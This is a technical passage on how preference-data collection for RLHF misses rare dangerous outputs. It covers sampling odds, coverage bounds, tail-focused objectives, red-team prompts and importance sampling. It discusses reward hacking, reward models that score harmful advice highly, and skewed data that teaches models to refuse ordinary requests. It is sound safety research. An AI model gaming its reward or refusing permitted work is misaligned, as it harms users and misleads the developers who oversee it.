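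Flattery is harder to match between two responses than length, because nobody can count it and the annotator may not notice it. Changing what the annotator sees may therefore help more than changing which responses are compared. A second camera would have exposed the robot hand. Similarly, an annotator who doesn't know what the user believes has less reason to prefer the answer that agrees with the user.

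## Do rare but important behaviors get compared at all?

Annotators can't reject a dangerous answer they never see, however easily they would recognize it. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 10,000 responses, and the developer buys 20,000 comparisons of randomly drawn pairs. Those pairs contain 40,000 responses, so the behavior appears about four times. If it occurs once in a million responses, the expected number is 0.04, and there is a 96% chance that no annotator sees it.

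Larger pools are only a partial solution. With sixteen candidates for each of 20,000 prompts, the pools hold 320,000 responses, including on average about 32 instances of the more common behavior and 0.32 of the rarer one. A random pair uses two of the sixteen candidates, so random selection shows annotators only about four of the 32. A perfect selection rule would show them all 32, but there is a 73% chance that the rarer behavior is in none of the pools, in which case no rule can select it.

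Changing the prompts helps much more. If 2,000 of the 20,000 queries use prompts that raise the rate to one in ten responses, annotators see about 400 instances, however rare the behavior is on other prompts. In about 360 of those queries, only one response shows the behavior, so the annotator's answer reveals whether they object to it. Both responses show it in about 20 others, which don't help answer that question.

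### What zero sightings show

If a behavior has probability $p$ per response, the chance of missing it in $N$ independent responses is $(1-p)^N$. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, build their study of missed failures on this formula. Setting the chance of a miss to 5% gives $p\approx 3/N$, the rule of three. After 40,000 responses in which the behavior never appears, one can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about one in 13,000. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a rate of one in 13,000 would mean nearly 190,000 incidents a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million such responses.

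The rule also assumes that the prompts resemble the ones users send. A low average rate can hide many prompts that occasionally go wrong. Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark through Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. With five responses per prompt, 7.50% of responses were unsafe, and 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe response. With 150 responses per prompt, the rate was almost the same, 7.54%, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response roughly doubled to 1,554.

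Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An AI judge decided which responses were harmful. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests even if every response were harmless.

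### Coverage

Theorists measure the gap between what annotators compared and what the trained policy will do with a coverage coefficient. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that produced the compared responses and $\pi$ a policy that training might reach. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use a bound $C$ on the largest ratio between the two:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\le C.$$

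If dangerous advice appears in 1 in 10,000 of the compared responses, which are drawn from $\mu$, and the trained policy $\pi$ gives it 1 time in 100, $C$ is at least 100. If $\pi$ can produce the advice but $\mu$ cannot, $C$ is infinite.

A large coefficient lets a negligible error in the data become a serious one after training. Suppose the dangerous advice has a true reward 5 below that of ordinary responses, but the reward model scores it 0.46 above them. If the advice makes up one response in 10,000, this error adds only 0.003 to the reward model's mean squared error, too little to notice. Yet with $\beta=0.1$, the best policy for those scores gives the advice a hundred times as often as before. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because the change produces a divergence of just 0.036, which is a penalty of 0.0036 units of reward.

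Song and colleagues prove that the trained policy's shortfall is at most of order $C\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error on the data. DPO and reinforcement learning need this bound for different sets of policies. DPO trained on a fixed dataset needs global coverage, meaning that $C$ must hold for every policy, because its loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. For example, suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference policy produces the first two half the time each and never produces the third. If annotators like the first two equally, a policy that produces each of them 40% of the time has the same DPO loss as the reference policy, even though it produces the third response 20% of the time and nobody has compared that response with anything.

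Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs coverage only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference policy. It samples from the current policy during training, so it would encounter the third response and apply the penalty. Song and colleagues add this penalty to DPO, using fresh responses but no new labels. On summaries, the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and its divergence from the reference policy fell from 69 to 49. They acknowledge that $C$ can still be very large for policies within the limit, as the medical advice example suggests.

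New labels on the current policy's responses can improve coverage from round to round. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by how much more the best policy's responses vary than the sampled ones in any direction of feature space. For a simple class of policies, it shows that on-policy DPO needs on the order of $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ labels to come within an error of $\varepsilon$, while any method limited to responses from the starting policy needs $C/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, these are $4.6\,C$ and $10{,}000\,C$ labels.

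However, each batch, including the first, has to exceed a threshold of order $C$, which can grow exponentially with the distance between the starting policy and the best one. If the starting policy almost never produces the best response, the first batch probably won't contain it. Kim, Yun and colleagues avoid this dependence with a version of G-optimality that chooses which responses to sample before training starts, but a developer would then need a way to produce those responses.

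Unlike the rare good responses in these results, rare bad responses become less common as the policy improves, so on-policy data covers them less and less well. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when it samples that response. They tested this with a tiny model that completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which let them calculate exactly the total probability of a list of mostly swear words. Standard training reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all.

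### Why averages neglect the tail

When the dangerous advice becomes a hundred times as common, the standard objective falls by only about 0.05. A friendlier tone that raised the reward of every other response by 0.06 would more than offset this drop.

Criteria for choosing pairs also neglect rare behaviors if they weight errors by how often the policy produces each response. In the trace criterion of Han and colleagues, a feature that marks the dangerous advice has a variance of about 0.0001 under a policy that gives it once in 10,000 times. The length feature in the earlier example had a variance of 0.16, so the criterion gives an error about length 1,600 times the weight of an error about the advice.

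The best design takes the square root of these variances, which reduces the neglect. It would put 2.4% of the labels on the advice, or 488 of 20,000, but the pools contain only about 32 instances of it. If no pool contains the advice, no pair measures that feature, and the criterion omits it from the calculation.

A developer can correct for this by weighting errors by severity, or by requiring equal precision on everything that matters, as worst-case criteria such as G-optimality aim to do. Both corrections leave fewer labels for ordinary behavior.

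| How the developer divides the labels | Share for dangerous advice | Extra labels needed to learn about length equally well |
|---|---|---|
| By variance under the policy | 2.4% | none |
| The same, with errors about the advice weighted 100 times as heavily | 20% | 22% |
| Equal precision on both features | 50% | 95% |

Estimating every concern with equal precision leaves fewer labels for each as the list grows. With 99 rare behaviors on the list, length would get 1% of the labels. Weighting concerns by severity takes fewer labels, but somebody has to choose the weights, because comparisons can't supply them. Over any affordable number of labels, a response loses essentially every comparison whether its reward is 10 lower or 1,000 lower. Comparing a bad answer with a catastrophic one would show which is worse, but not by how much if the annotators all agree.

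Training objectives can also focus on the tail. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF that maximizes conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward of the worst $\alpha$ fraction of responses. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, instead constrain the whole distribution of safety costs relative to the reference policy's. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), a study of simulated navigation and locomotion, describes policies that meet a limit on average cost but exceed it on average over their worst 10% of episodes. Its attempts to control the tail had mixed results.

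Focusing on the tail may not always sacrifice average quality. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) train policies on risk-adjusted preferences, which penalize a response for doing very badly against some opponents even if it wins on average. They report better safety win rates and no statistically significant drop in the overall win rate.

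But changing the objective doesn't add examples of the dangerous advice to the batch. If $\alpha$ is 10%, the advice makes up 0.1% of the tail, so its weight rises only tenfold. If $\alpha$ is 0.01%, the tail could consist entirely of such advice, but a batch of 64 prompts with sixteen responses each contains an instance only about 10% of the time. In *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation*, Ahn and Kim (2025) study the same scarcity in general simulations and find that standard estimates of extreme risk become unreliable. They instead compare how quickly each option's losses become less frequent as they grow larger, a trend that can't be measured for a failure that either happens or doesn't.

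### Why uncertainty doesn't reveal unknown problems

An uncertainty-based rule that relies on ensemble disagreement can miss errors that all the members share, because they don't disagree about them. The rule otherwise seems well suited to finding where the reward model is unreliable.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that had to reach a goal on a square map without entering a trap. During training, the agent started near the goal, in the corner opposite the trap, so it rarely came near the trap. The reward model, an ensemble trained on labels for the agent's actual movements, rated continuing past the goal toward the trap's corner as good. It didn't classify any trap position as unsafe. When the agent later started in the trap's corner, it failed 75% of the time.

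Labeling the reward model's most confident predictions could expose such a mistake, but only if the behavior appears among them. A random audit of 1,000 confident predictions will probably catch an error that affects 1% of them, but it has only about a 10% chance of including an error that affects one in 10,000.

### Choosing prompts where failures are likely

A stratified budget reserves a minimum number of labels for each kind of prompt. Suppose one in 10,000 responses gives dangerous medical advice, and all of these responses answer questions about drug doses, which make up 1% of traffic. Among answers to those questions, the rate is one in 100. If each query compares two responses, spending 2,000 queries on dose questions would show annotators about 40 instances, ten times as many as 20,000 random queries would. This works only if the developer guesses the right category, so part of the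 budget should stay random.

A first round of sampling can improve the guess about which prompts have hidden failures. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the results of five responses per prompt, then used it to rank the prompts that had shown no failures. The top tenth of that ranking contained 25.4% of the prompts that later failed within 150 responses for Qwen, and 18.7% for Gemma 3n E4B. A random tenth would contain 10%. The gain is useful, but most of the hidden failures were still in the other nine tenths. The labels were also imperfect, since the AI judge agreed with a human reviewer on only 80% of 200 responses.

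Red-team prompts, which people or models write to provoke failures, can raise the rate much further. But they may miss failures that occur on innocent questions, or provoke different failures from the ones users will meet. The reward model may also learn to react to the strange prompt instead of the bad answer.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as a deliberate attack. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst rewording. The worst case exaggerates the typical effect, but it shows that one can infer little from a single version of a question.

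### Drawing rare responses more often

Importance sampling leaves the prompt alone and draws responses from a modified model that misbehaves more often. Angell and colleagues build such a model by activation steering. They take the average difference between the original model's internal activations on unsafe and safe examples, then add it to the activations while the model writes. Let $p$ be the original model's distribution, $q$ the modified one's, and $h(y)$ equal 1 if a judge flags the response. From $k$ responses, the estimated rate in the original model is

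$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i).$$

If the steered model gives the dangerous advice in a tenth of its responses and the original in one of 10,000, the instances get an average weight of 0.001. A thousand responses from the steered model then contain about 100 instances, whose weights add up to about 0.1. Dividing by the thousand responses gives an estimate of one in 10,000. A thousand responses from the original model would probably contain no instances.

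The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Angell and colleagues checked it against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which can measure a rate of one in 10,000 only roughly and are too few to check some of their smaller estimates, such as five in a trillion. The worst danger is that steering may not make every kind of harmful answer more likely. If two kinds are equally common and steering raises the rate of only one, the estimate will be about half the true rate and may still look precise. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

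Weighted ensemble sampling, the method of Liu, Didier and colleagues, uses only text from the original model. It pauses generation at several points, groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end badly, and gives each group about the same number of continuations. For example, if five of 100 unfinished responses look suspicious and each response has a weight of 0.01, the method copies some of the suspicious ones and drops some of the others until there are 50 of each. Each group keeps its total weight, so the suspicious responses now weigh 0.001 each and the others 0.019. If ten of the suspicious responses and none of the others end in the behavior, its estimated probability is 0.01.

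The estimate is correct on average no matter how well the groups predict the outcome. But if the beginning of a response doesn't help predict how it will end, the method finds few extra instances. Those it does find may share their opening sentences, which would make the comparisons less varied.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) adapts a wider set of such techniques from statistical physics and chemistry. All this work aims to measure how often rare responses occur, not to collect preferences about them. But a developer could add the rare responses found this way to the candidate pool and pair each with an ordinary response to the same prompt.

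### Writing the missing comparison

The developer can also create the response instead of waiting for a model to produce it. An editor could take a good answer about a drug, multiply the dose by ten, and have an annotator compare the two versions. Writing one such pair takes a few minutes. This method works however rare the behavior is, but only for behaviors that someone has thought of.

Reddy and colleagues automated this step for control tasks in 2019 with a method called ReQueST. They first train a model of how the environment behaves, then use it to construct hypothetical behavior for a person to label as good, neutral or unsafe. The method looks for four kinds of behavior:

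- behavior on which the reward models disagree most;
- behavior with the highest predicted reward, which may turn out to be reward hacking;
- behavior with the lowest predicted reward, which adds unsafe examples;
- behavior unlike anything already labeled.

The second and fourth kinds don't depend on the reward model's estimate of its own uncertainty. On the map with the trap, ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe position without the agent visiting any, and the trained agent never entered the trap.

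The labels came from simulated users, and the search was fairly easy because the method could construct any position on the map. In another test, the method had to classify handwritten digits that were missing from the training task, but the model that generated its queries had been trained on all ten digits. A generator may not be able to construct a rare behavior if its training data included nothing like it.

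Making queries more informative can also make them less realistic. Unrealistic queries were essential on the map, but in a car-racing game the method did best when it kept to behavior that was possible under its model. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) later used ReQueST with real people and reduced unsafe behavior about tenfold compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. It still relied on people's ability to recognize unsafe situations.

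### Training against the tail

Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to keep finding low-reward responses that the policy might write. Each training step raises the policy's average reward as usual and lowers the probability of the responses the second model found. In the two-token experiment, this reduced the probability of the listed words far below the level where standard training had stalled, while keeping average reward almost the same.

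They also tried RePULSe on models of 135 million and about a billion parameters, with 20,000 prompts. Each RePULSe step needs about twice as many samples, so they gave it half as many updates as the alternatives. It still achieved a better trade-off between average reward and the rate of very bad responses, at least where that rate was low. The advantage probably depends on the policy being nearly fully trained, since otherwise the lost updates would do more harm. A model that rarely misbehaves may also give the second model too little to learn from.

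RePULSe relies on the reward model to give bad responses low scores. If the reward model scores the dangerous medical advice above ordinary answers, the second model isn't trained to find it, and training makes the advice more common. Adversarial searches that use another reward model can catch some of these cases. Having annotators judge a sample of what the second model finds would correct the opposite mistake, where the reward model scores harmless answers too low.

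### What a skewed sample does to ordinary behavior

Collecting rare cases can train the reward model to score common ones incorrectly. If the model refuses risky prompts 90% of the time and gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, about 360 of the 2,000 queries on risky prompts compare a refusal with a harmful answer. Annotators prefer the refusal in 95% of them. The other 18,000 queries use ordinary prompts. If the model refuses these 1% of the time, about 356 queries compare a refusal with a helpful answer, and annotators prefer the helpful answer in 95% of them.

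Risky prompts make up a tenth of the budget but half of the comparisons that involve a refusal. Refusals win about 50% of those comparisons. If risky prompts are 0.1% of real traffic, refusals would win only 6% in a representative sample. In the worst case, the reward model can't tell risky prompts from ordinary ones and learns no penalty for refusing, when it should have learned one of about 2.8 units. Training then does not discourage the policy from refusing ordinary requests.

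Weighting the answers by real traffic removes the distortion. Each answer on a risky prompt then counts 0.01 times and each answer on an ordinary prompt 1.11 times. But the 360 informative comparisons now count as only 3.6, about as many as random sampling would have provided, so the developer loses most of the influence they paid for. Full weights make sense for estimating how often something happens. For training, the weight on a rare case should also reflect how much harm it does.

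A better remedy is to add harmless prompts that resemble the risky ones, to help the reward model tell the two apart. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program uses some of the same words as a threat. If the model refuses half the time on 1,000 such prompts, drawing one random pair of responses per prompt gives about 500 comparisons between a refusal and an answer, in which the refusal should lose.
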